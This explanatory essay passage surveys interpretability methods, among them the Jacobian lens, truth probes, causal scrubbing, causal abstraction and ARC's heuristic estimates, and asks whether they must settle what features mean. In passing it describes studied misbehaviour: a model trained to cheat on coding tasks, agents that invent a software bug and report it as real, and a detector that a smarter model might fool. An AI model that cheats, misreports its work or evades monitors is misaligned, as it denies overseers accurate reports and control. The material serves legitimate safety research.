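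Two years later, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah called part of their wording confusing because their definition of a linear representation had mixed the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features behave linearly. Features behave linearly if their vectors add up when they occur together and a stronger feature is a longer version of the same vector. Suppose a network stores the day of the week in two activations, with the days spaced around a circle. If Monday is (1, 0), a more intense Monday is (2, 0), and moving around the circle changes the day. This network has at least seven features if each one has to be a single direction, but the whole circle can be one feature if features only have to behave linearly. Olah preferred the second definition but was "not at all confident" that it would last, and wrote that definitions should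 be fluid in research.

Most of the cautions in the 2025 work on attribution graphs, such as Ameisen and colleagues' warning about their account of addition, are about whether a graph matches the model's computation, not whether a feature's label is right.

### The global workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) contains both careful disclaimers and bold descriptions. It introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a model, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's output at that point in the text or later, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. This gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce it. Applied to the activations at one point in a text, the lens gives a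 ranked list of words. The researchers call patterns made up of a few of these directions the "J-space".

In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

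Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several functions of consciously accessible information in people. The model can report what is in it, for example, and use it to reason in several steps. They also say what they don't claim, with a reason each time:

- They take no position on subjective experience, because its relation to these functions is widely debated.
- They don't claim that the model has the full architecture of the brain's "global workspace", the theory behind their experiments, because several parts of that architecture have no clear counterpart in the model.
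- They don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch every harmful plan, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass it and a plan's main concept might have no single-token name.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary post for a wider audience, adds another reason for caution about whether models have experiences, which is that it is unclear whether any scientific experiment could settle the question. But the post makes a bold claim about what the model represents, describing the method as a way to see "what Claude is thinking but not saying".

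Gurnee and colleagues' paper and the Anthropic post describe one result differently. The researchers told a model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the same model before it was trained to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively read this as a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking, but said they had no evidence that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, caused the words to appear. The Anthropic post also hedges, saying that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails", but it doesn't mention this lack of evidence.

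Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their queries, during their discussions with one of its authors. Some of the report's caution may therefore come from its critics, though this is an inference.

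### A model that "knows" when it is lying

Other researchers have been much less restrained. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a probe to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's "internal belief" and titled the paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

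The table compares eight works and separates the reasons that researchers stated from those that are only inferred here.

| Work | Claim | Left open | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | what a class looks like according to the network's score | what hidden units mean | inferred: the method needs only the score |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | each input's share of a change in output | the network's logic | inferred: the scores are the same for any network with the same outputs |
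| Elhage and colleagues | a network can store more features than it has dimensions | the final definition of "feature" | stated: it is too early to fix one |
| Olah, for Anthropic | "linear" should refer to adding and scaling | whether the definition will last | stated: definitions should change with research |
| Ameisen and colleagues | which features influenced an output | exactly how each path works | inferred: the interventions matched the account only roughly |
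| *Emergent phases of superposition* | when a toy network represents some or all features | what a feature is in a real network | inferred: a fixed list makes the mathematics exact |
| Gurnee and colleagues | some patterns work like consciously accessible information | subjective experience | stated: its link to these functions is debated |
| Azaria and Mitchell | a model "knows" when it is lying | nothing, in the title | none |

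Elhage and colleagues, like Olah, limited their claims about meaning because they wanted to keep their definitions flexible. Gurnee and colleagues did so because they were cautious about consciousness. These stated reasons have little to do with theories of content, and none is an objection in principle to saying what an internal state is about.

### Silence, disclaimers and stipulated definitions

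A paper can leave meaning open by not mentioning it, by stating that it makes no claim about it, or by giving a word such as "feature" a technical definition. For example, the unit h2 in the small XOR network is above zero only when both inputs are on. A paper that didn't mention meaning would report that raising h2 lowers the output. A paper with a disclaimer would report that h2 is active when both inputs are on, and add that this may not be what h2 represents. A paper that defined its terms could call h2 "the both-on feature" and explain that the name means only that h2 is active when both inputs are on.

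Leaving out a discussion of meaning does no harm if a paper's method has no bearing on meaning, as with integrated gradients. It is riskier if the paper goes on to use words like "represents" and "detects", because readers have to guess how much these words mean.

A disclaimer rules out only the conclusions it mentions. The workspace paper's disclaimer about subjective experience, for instance, leaves open whether the "spider" pattern is about spiders, the word "spider" or neither. Readers could easily assume that it also limits the paper's claims about what such patterns represent.

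A stipulated definition can be too thin to support the conclusions an author wants to draw, even though it can't be false. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of a network's representation, such as a line or a plane. By this definition, each of the infinitely many lines through the origin in the XOR network's hidden layer is a feature. The researchers accept this because they treat whether any given feature means something as a separate empirical question.

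A reader can check whether a paper has kept to a stipulated definition by substituting the definition for the word. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the response, and the paper describes this as "a representation of deceptive intent". Given how the lens works, the finding is that the activations there would, on average, make the model more likely to say those words. The experiment supports that claim well, since the words were almost absent from a comparison model.

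The claim about intent needs more evidence. The words were already common earlier in training, after the model had read artificial documents about cheating but before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They might therefore reflect a topic the model had read about as much as anything it intended to do.

### An argument for leaving meaning open

None of these researchers sets out a full argument for restraint. The one below is a reconstruction, based partly on the reasons they give and partly on how they work:

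1. Theories of content disagree about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.
2. The available tests measure correlations and effects, not what a state is about.
3. If a method depends on one theory of content, it fails when that theory does.
4. Researchers can reach their practical goals without settling what internal states mean.

If all of this is true, a method paper loses little by describing effects and leaving meaning open.

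Theories of representation disagree about whether h2 misrepresents an input in which one number is 2 and the other 0. That is a good reason not to choose between "both inputs are on" and "the sum exceeds one". But many theorists accept the conditions of information and use that Harding tests, and biologists study species without agreeing on what a species is. The disagreement shouldn't stop a paper from saying that a feature active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge has more to do with the bridge than with French grammar.

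On some theories, a state is about something because it has the right causes and effects, so measuring those is how to find out what it is about, even though no test measures this directly. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. They then replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in the same way each time, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This rules out some descriptions of the pattern, such as that it merely made the model say "Paris", because such a pattern would not have affected all four answers. The experiment doesn't separate the country from the word "France", because the lens finds patterns through words.

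Correlations can also show that a particular description of a feature is wrong, even if they are compatible with several others. A feature is specific to a concept if the concept is usually present when the feature is active, and sensitive to it if the feature is usually active when the concept is present. A list of the texts on which a feature is most active tests only specificity. In the 2024 updates from Anthropic, Turner, Jermyn and Batson used Claude to search 160,000 snippets of text for each of several concepts, and checked whether the matching features were active. Without needing a theory of content, they found that the labels did not describe the features perfectly, and saw some evidence that several features together covered a broad topic.

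### Whether restraint protects a paper from refutation

A method that doesn't depend on a disputed theory remains usable if that theory is rejected. Activation patching, for example, would give the same results even if philosophers rejected every current theory of content. But a paper that avoids every claim about meaning also gives critics less to refute, and the replies to Azaria and Mitchell show that a bold claim can prompt useful criticism.

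According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes didn't generalise well. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first problem and intervened on the activations to address the second. If Azaria and Mitchell had reported only the accuracy of a probe, critics could still have tested it on new data. But they would have had less reason to ask whether the model used the information, because nobody would have claimed that the model had beliefs.

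Research on introspection in language models had a similar history. A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a concept researchers had inserted into its activations. Lederman and Mahowald later argued that the results showed that the model could notice a change, but not that it had direct access to what the change was about. They could propose this narrower reading because the study had made a specific claim about introspection.

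Changing a definition can also shield a theory from refutation, but the theory remains testable if its author still says what evidence would count against it. When other researchers found features with more than one dimension, Olah changed the definition of a linear representation so that these features no longer counted against the theory. He also said that it would be a serious problem if features didn't add and scale in the way he described, and that researchers would then have to start over.

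A method can be separated from bold claims about what its results mean. Philosophers' criticism of Azaria and Mitchell's title, for example, didn't make their probe less accurate. Researchers can therefore describe a method in neutral terms, present a claim about meaning alongside it as a hypothesis, and state what result would refute that hypothesis. Refuting it would then not discredit the method.

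### Practical goals that depend on meaning

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports the idea that researchers can change a model's behaviour without a theory of content. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without any interruption, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to report on its progress. A score of 0 meant that the report openly admitted the invention, and a score of 1 that it presented the bug as real:

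| Model | Normal | With 176 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The 176 directions belonged to words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent after the training. Removing them undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement, so most of the improvement on this test depended on them, whatever they represent. On a second test, with role-play scenarios, removing 63 such directions undid only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model somewhat more deceptive.

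Other goals, such as detecting lies, are harder to describe without talking about meaning. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, and deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief. To detect a lie from a model's activations, researchers would need to find something like a belief and compare it with what the model says. A detector of false sentences would raise many false alarms, because jokes, stories and honest mistakes can contain false sentences that aren't lies. Researchers could instead define deception by its effect on users, but they would then have much less reason to look inside the model.

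Elhage and colleagues met a related difficulty. They hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers say, for example, that it had no feature for deceptive behaviour. But they recognised that this wasn't quite what they wanted, because a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A more useful guarantee might be that such features play no part in certain circuits. Researchers would still have to know which features concern deception to give that guarantee. The claim that practical goals don't depend on meaning is therefore true of many attempts to change behaviour, but doubtful for attempts to certify that a model doesn't lie.

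### Stating the causal quantity

Joshi and colleagues propose a more exact alternative to disclaimers. They want interpretability papers to state three things:

- the estimand, which is the precise quantity the method is trying to measure;
- the intervention class, meaning the kinds of change to the network that would be needed to measure it;
- the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart.

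One way to limit claims about meaning is to sort questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence that answers one kind of question doesn't by itself answer the next. The main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations predict refusal, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result holds for new ways of tricking the model.

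The scheme is easy to apply to the XOR network, with its four inputs equally common:

| Question | Result for h2 | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Association: is h2 active when both inputs are on? | yes, and only then | "both on" is decodable from h2 |
| Intervention: does holding h2 at 0 change the average output? | it rises from 0.5 to 1 | h2 affects the output on these inputs |
| Counterfactual: what would the output for (1, 1) have been with h2 at 0? | 2 instead of 0 | h2 made a difference in this case |

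An unused copy of h2 would show the same association but no effect in the other two rows. An author who named the estimand would therefore have to say which of these quantities the experiment measured, and "h2 detects that both inputs are on" would be too imprecise.

The counterfactual question is easy to answer here because anyone can change one value and rerun the network on the same input. Rerunning a language model on a prompt is just as simple, but it is much harder to know which change to the activations corresponds to a concept such as refusal. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on such texts can't identify either one separately, so an accurate report would put both in the same equivalence class. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart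 with a magnet.

Their proposal deals with the worry about refutation better than a disclaimer does. A disclaimer only lists claims that a paper doesn't make, whereas another group can measure an estimand and get a different value. The proposal would also make some titles less exciting. Azaria and Mitchell's probe alone would support the claim that the truth of a statement is decodable from a model's activations, but not the claim that the model knows when it is lying.

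Joshi and colleagues go further and say that determining what a feature means requires counterfactual evidence. Such evidence may be necessary, but the small network is a reason to think it isn't enough. We can use its formula to answer every counterfactual question about h2, including what happens when one input is 2 and the other is 0. Theorists can agree on all those answers and still disagree about whether h2 represents "both inputs are on" or "the sum exceeds one", because they disagree about which answers determine content.

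## Testing an explanation without a theory of meaning

Researchers can test an explanation of the small XOR network without deciding what h2 represents, as long as the explanation predicts the numbers the network produces. Two general methods, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, test explanations by swapping activations between inputs. The Alignment Research Center instead judges an explanation by how well it helps an algorithm predict a network's average behaviour.

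### Causal scrubbing

Researchers often test an account of a circuit by knocking out parts of the network, but they usually design each knockout by hand and judge the result themselves. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed an automatic procedure in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. In their procedure, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of what the network supposedly computes, and a mapping that pairs each step of the simpler graph with a part of the network. For the XOR network, the simpler graph might contain the steps "number of inputs on" and "both on", which together give the answer. The mapping would pair the first step with h1 and the second with h2.

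Such a hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. If h2 matters only because it separates "both on" from everything else, then its activation on (1, 0) should do just as well as its activation on (0, 0). A program makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. It picks an input at random.
2. For each part that has a role in the hypothesis, it picks another input for which that role has the same value, and uses the part's activation on that input.
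3. For parts without a role, it uses activations from any random input.
4. If a part depends on earlier parts that have roles of their own, it treats those in the same way, and so on back to the input.
5. It calculates the output from this mixture and compares it with the right answer for the original input.

After many repetitions, the program averages the errors, or losses, and works out how much of the network's performance has survived:

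score = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)

Here L_network is the network's normal loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that the answers are unrelated to the outputs.

Suppose the four inputs of the XOR network are equally common and the loss is the squared error. L_network is then 0, and L_random is 0.5, because a shuffled answer is off by 1 half the time. Three hypotheses get these scores:

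| Hypothesis | L_scrubbed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| h1 is the number of inputs on, h2 is "both on" | 0 | 100% |
| h1 is "at least one on", h2 is "both on" | 0.33 | 33% |
| h1 is the number of inputs on, h2 has no role | 1.5 | −200% |

Under the second hypothesis, the program may take h1 from any of the three input pairs with at least one input on. For (1, 1), it therefore gets an h1 of 1 in two cases out of three, and the output becomes −1 instead of 0. Under the third hypothesis, swapping h2 freely does more damage than shuffling the answers, because the network doesn't compute the answer from h1 alone. The hypothesis seems plausible because the number of inputs on is enough to work out XOR. Chan and colleagues warn that the score isn't very meaningful as a fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%, and use it mainly to compare hypotheses.

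When people say that a part of a network doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no task-relevant information about the current input, and rarely that the network could do without it. The test therefore replaces the part's activation with one from another input, instead of with 0 or an average. This removes the information but keeps the activation within its usual range.

Chan and colleagues tried the method on two small transformers. One had learned to tell whether the parentheses in a sequence were balanced. The researchers had felt they understood this model, and their broad account of it held up, but some of their more detailed claims about how it stored information did not. In the other, a language model, they studied induction heads, which help continue repeated patterns. The usual description of these heads was too simple, because they used information from several sources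 to determine where to attend.

### What causal scrubbing fails to reject

A hypothesis can get a perfect score without explaining how a network works. For example, a hypothesis could match the whole XOR network to a simpler graph whose only step is a table of the right answers for the four inputs. This allows swaps only between inputs with the same answer, so the score is 100%. The hypothesis is true, but it doesn't explain what h1 and h2 do.

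Chan and colleagues' method lets researchers rewrite a network's computation in any form that gives the same outputs on the data. This is often useful, for example to split a sum into terms and test each one separately. But researchers can also replace the network with a lookup table and then explain the table. Chan and colleagues describe this freedom as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. When two hypotheses score equally, they prefer the more specific one, but they don't define specificity.

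A false hypothesis can also get full marks if its errors cancel out. Suppose a network should count how many of two inputs are on, but always answers one too many, so that y = x1 + x2 + 1. Somebody proposes that only x1 matters. The program then replaces x2 with a random value:

| Real x2 | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
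| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average error is 1 both before and after the swaps, so the score is 100% even though the network uses x2. The swaps make some answers worse and accidentally correct others. This can't happen in a network that makes no errors, because the swaps have nothing to correct. With other networks, researchers can guard against it by comparing losses on each input as well as on average. Chan and colleagues chose averages so they wouldn't have to explain every random fluctuation in a model's behaviour. They also recommend something like adversarial validation, in which someone looks for flaws in a hypothesis that has passed the test.

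The program uses the label "both on" only to sort inputs into groups within which it may swap activations. The labels "not both on" and "the sum exceeds one" sort the four inputs into the same two groups, so they get the same score. Informally, pairing h2 with "both on" means that h2 represents "both on", but Chan and colleagues note that the mapping "has no content", because it doesn't specify which activation goes with which value. They acknowledge that they test a weaker claim than one about representation, and consider it strong enough for the mechanistic hypotheses they care about.

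### Causal abstraction

The hypothesis that h1 is "at least one on" scored only 33%, but would score 100% if any output above 0.5 counted as a 1, because none of its swaps moves the output to the wrong side of 0.5. So whether an account is accurate depends on how closely it has to match the network. Causal abstraction is the theory of this relation between a detailed system and a simpler description of it.

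Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network whose numbers are all known but whose workings are opaque. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value given the others. To link the two models, researchers assign a group of the network's parts to each variable of the algorithm and supply a function that translates the activations of those parts into the variable's value. They leave out any unassigned parts. For h2, the translation could be "0 means false, 1 means true".

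The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then making the matching change to the algorithm. Scientists have used the same theory to analyse weather patterns, brains and epidemics.

Researchers usually test the relation with interchange interventions, which Méloux and colleagues used to match units to algorithms for XOR. In each intervention, researchers patch the network and make the matching change to the algorithm. The accuracy score is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

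Take the algorithm "answer 1 if at least one input is on and not both". The XOR network has four inputs, each of which can receive the value of h2 from any of the four, so there are 16 possible swaps:

| Step paired with h2 | How the outputs have to match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| both on | same side of 0.5 | 16/16 |
| both on | exactly | 10/16 |
| at least one on | same side of 0.5 | 6/16 |

The swap from (1, 0) into (1, 1) shows why the first two rows differ. It sets h2 to 0 and leaves h1 at 2, so the network gives 2. With "both on" set to false, the algorithm gives 1. Both outputs are above 0.5 but they aren't equal. An algorithm that subtracts twice "both on" from the number of inputs that are on would match the network exactly on all 16 swaps. The mistaken pairing in the last row fails even the lenient standard.

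Many features are spread across several units. Earlier versions of the theory could only replace a variable's whole rule, which is too crude when several features share the same units. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended it to interventions that change only part of a rule, such as changing the activations along a single direction. The extended theory covers distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders. The researcher still chooses the translation, and a high score means little if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

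The translation makes a claim about the network more definite than in causal scrubbing, but it doesn't settle what the network represents. Suppose researchers also test the input (2, 0), for which the network gives 0. The algorithm gives 1 if its step is "both on", but 0 if the step is "the sum exceeds one", so the test favours the second description. But a theorist who thinks that h2 misrepresents (2, 0) as a case of "both on" would have predicted the mismatch between the network and the "both on" version. In causal abstraction, the mismatch counts against that version of the algorithm, because the method has no separate way to record that the network got something wrong about the world.

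### LIME, integrated gradients and patching in one framework

Geiger and colleagues also apply the theory to methods that produce heuristic explanations. They describe LIME as approximate abstraction by a model with only two variables, the input and the output. LIME's formula for the XOR network near (1, 1) was y = 2 − x1 − x2. Swapping the entire input means running the network on a different one. When tested this way, the formula agrees with the network on three of the four inputs.

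Integrated gradients are related to interchange interventions, and the XOR network shows how the two can agree. With h1 held at 2, h2 moves in a straight line from 1, its value on (1, 1), to 0, its value on (1, 0). The slope of the output with respect to h2 is −2 all the way, and h2 changes by −1, so its score is 2. Replacing h2's value on (1, 1) with its value on (1, 0) raises the output by the same amount. The two match because of completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line. Only h2 changes along this line, so that difference is the effect of the swap.

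Patching a single part tests a chain of three variables, from the input through the part to the output. A full circuit has many more. The methods can therefore be ranked by how many intermediate steps their simplified models contain. LIME has none, patching one part has one, and the account of GPT-2's attention heads has many more. On this view, heuristic and mechanistic explanations differ in degree.

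A model without intermediate variables is still a special case, however, because it can't predict the effect of holding h2 at 0. Geiger and colleagues continue to contrast mechanistic with "behavioral" interpretability. Their framework lets us measure both kinds of explanation with the same score, but a high score for LIME's formula supports different predictions from a high score for an account of h1 and h2.

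### Estimates that assume no hidden structure

Chan and colleagues credit part of their approach to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to understand and predict neural networks. ARC calls its accounts of networks "heuristic explanations" or "heuristic arguments". The second name is less confusing here because a heuristic argument is based on a network's internal structure and has little in common with a heat map.

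ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts from the problem that a proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof. Shorter proofs used the model's structure but gave looser bounds, because they had to assume the worst case for everything they left out. ARC thinks this makes useful proofs about large networks unrealistic.

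Mathematicians face the same difficulty with π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are zeros, but 1/10 is the obvious estimate if nobody knows of any pattern in the digits. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes there is no structure beyond what has been pointed out, makes a best estimate on that basis, and revises it if more is pointed out. Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. When they trace a curve detector to an earlier one, they assume no other unit cancels the connection unless they find one that does. For the small transformer, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

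For example, we can estimate the XOR network's average output without running it. Suppose each input is on half the time, independently of the other, so their sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If we know nothing else about the sum, we might assume it follows a bell curve. Then h1 would average about 1.025 and h2 about 0.282, so we would estimate the output as 1.025 − 2 × 0.282 ≈ 0.46. If we also use the fact that the sum can only be 0, 1 or 2, the averages become 1 and 0.25, and the estimate becomes 0.5, which is exact.

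### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how good a heuristic argument is by how surprising the network's behaviour remains once we have the argument. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads is worth 1 bit. The argument itself also has a cost, because a long enough list of special patterns would fit anything:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

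The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves that use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation has pointed out so far | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | about 107.25 bits |
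| the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | about 107.17 bits |
| the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so each adds 1 bit of surprise. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit to the total. But an OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each output now adds only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

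The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Describing this takes 15 bits, one for each pair. Each signal in the first layer is therefore the exact opposite of its partner, with a correlation of −1. If one partner gate is AND and the other is OR, their outputs are still opposites. If both are the same type, the correlation is zero on average. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gate types, so both cases count as equally likely in the estimate, and the correlation halves with each layer until it reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

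The total has fallen by less than a tenth of a bit so far, but the pattern of NOT gates makes one last step possible, which is to note that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, which relate AND, OR and NOT, the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. This heuristic argument is now a proof, although heuristic arguments don't have to become proofs in general.

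ARC knows that a better explanation is unlikely because the circuit was built by choosing the top half at random and then negating it. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Surprise accounting also penalises lookup tables for their length, whereas causal scrubbing accepts them without penalty. A table of the circuit's outputs needs 256 bits, far more than 23. But a table can be the right explanation if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no shorter account exists. For the XOR network, a table of four answers takes only 4 bits, and any description of h1 and h2 would probably take more. By this measure, a mechanism is worth describing only if it accounts for enough cases to save more bits than its description takes.

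### Explanations for algorithms to read

An explanation can have a low total surprise and still be useless to a person. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects that explanations of real networks may be as large as the networks and just as hard to understand. ARC wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to take such an explanation as input and calculate how the network will behave. It aims for a full explanation, whereas most interpretability researchers aim for a partial understanding that people can share.

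The complete log of a network's calculations was also unreadable, but it covered only one input. ARC's explanations have to support estimates over a range of inputs, including rare ones. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. All three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see the catastrophe happen. But a tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

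ARC therefore compares its methods with random sampling. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every network, there is an explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network which lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes a certain time and gives a certain typical error. In that time, the algorithm's estimate has to satisfy

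(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

This has a loophole, because the explanation could contain only the true average. ARC closes it by adding a second input, the context, which is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The algorithm has to do well on average over all contexts, and the explanation is too short to list an answer for each.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't define formally. Roughly, the algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network gives 1 on each of a hundred inputs that the algorithm checks. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for only those hundred inputs and assume an average of 0 for the rest, until it received an explanation that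 covered them. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* proposes the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This definition would be circular at present, because the principle contains the undefined word "mechanistic".

None of this requires a view about what a network represents. The 23-bit explanation of the gate circuit would be the same whether its eight inputs stood for symptoms, weather reports or nothing. What the outputs mean does matter when somebody has to decide which ones count as catastrophic. ARC imagines a separate detector for this, perhaps built from other AI models, and acknowledges that a smarter model might fool it. Even an accurate estimate of how often the detector will raise an alarm is useful only to the extent that the detector identifies catastrophic outputs correctly.

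### Results up to 2026

ARC's first major result on neural networks is about untrained ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks with random weights. They wanted to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs without running it.

Their method extends the bell-curve estimate for the XOR network. It describes the activations in each layer by their averages and how they vary together. More accurate versions also use higher cumulants, which are numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. The method then calculates how each layer's weights and activation function change this description, working through the network to the output.

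For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε is small enough. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, but they tested ReLU networks experimentally. With 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

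The advantage was greatest for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take, the new method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error of under 30%. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because nobody has seriously optimised the software.

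The larger limitation is that these networks are untrained. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track, and people want explanations of learned behaviour. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported progress, but no full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

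*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks isn't much harder than training them. The director considers the first very likely and the second less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. As an example of the work remaining, the post says that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solves simple, randomly generated maths problems, but can't yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

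## Can an explanation stay neutral about meaning?

ARC's estimates don't depend on what a network represents, but ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations. An explanation for people usually matches parts of the network to the steps of an algorithm and names those parts, and it sometimes supports a verdict such as "the model is lying". Assumptions about meaning can enter at any of these points, even when researchers try to avoid them.

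### How any network can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction lets researchers translate a network's activations into other variables before comparing the network with an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can take any form, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs.

A small example shows how this can happen. Add a third hidden unit to the XOR network, h3 = x1, and give it a weight of 0 in the output, so that it has no effect. Somebody now proposes that the network stores x1 in h3, compares it with x2, and answers 1 if they differ. Ordinary patching refutes this, because changing h3 never changes the output. But suppose we first translate the hidden layer into three new variables:

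a = h3

b = h1 − h3

c = h2 − a·b

The translation loses no information, since h3 = a, h1 = a + b and h2 = c + a·b. On the four inputs, a equals x1, b equals x2, and c is always 0. Now pair the algorithm's stored value with a. Run the network on (1, 1), replace a with its value on (0, 0), and translate back:

| | a | b | c | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
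| After the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm also outputs 1 here, because the stored value is now 0 and x2 is 1. The outputs match exactly for all 16 possible swaps because the product a·b recalculates h2 whenever a changes. The translation does the comparison that the algorithm was supposed to locate in the network.

A linear translation couldn't do this, because the output after a linear swap is the sum of two terms, one that depends on the original input and one that depends on the input supplying the new value, and no such sum can compute XOR.

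The general theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
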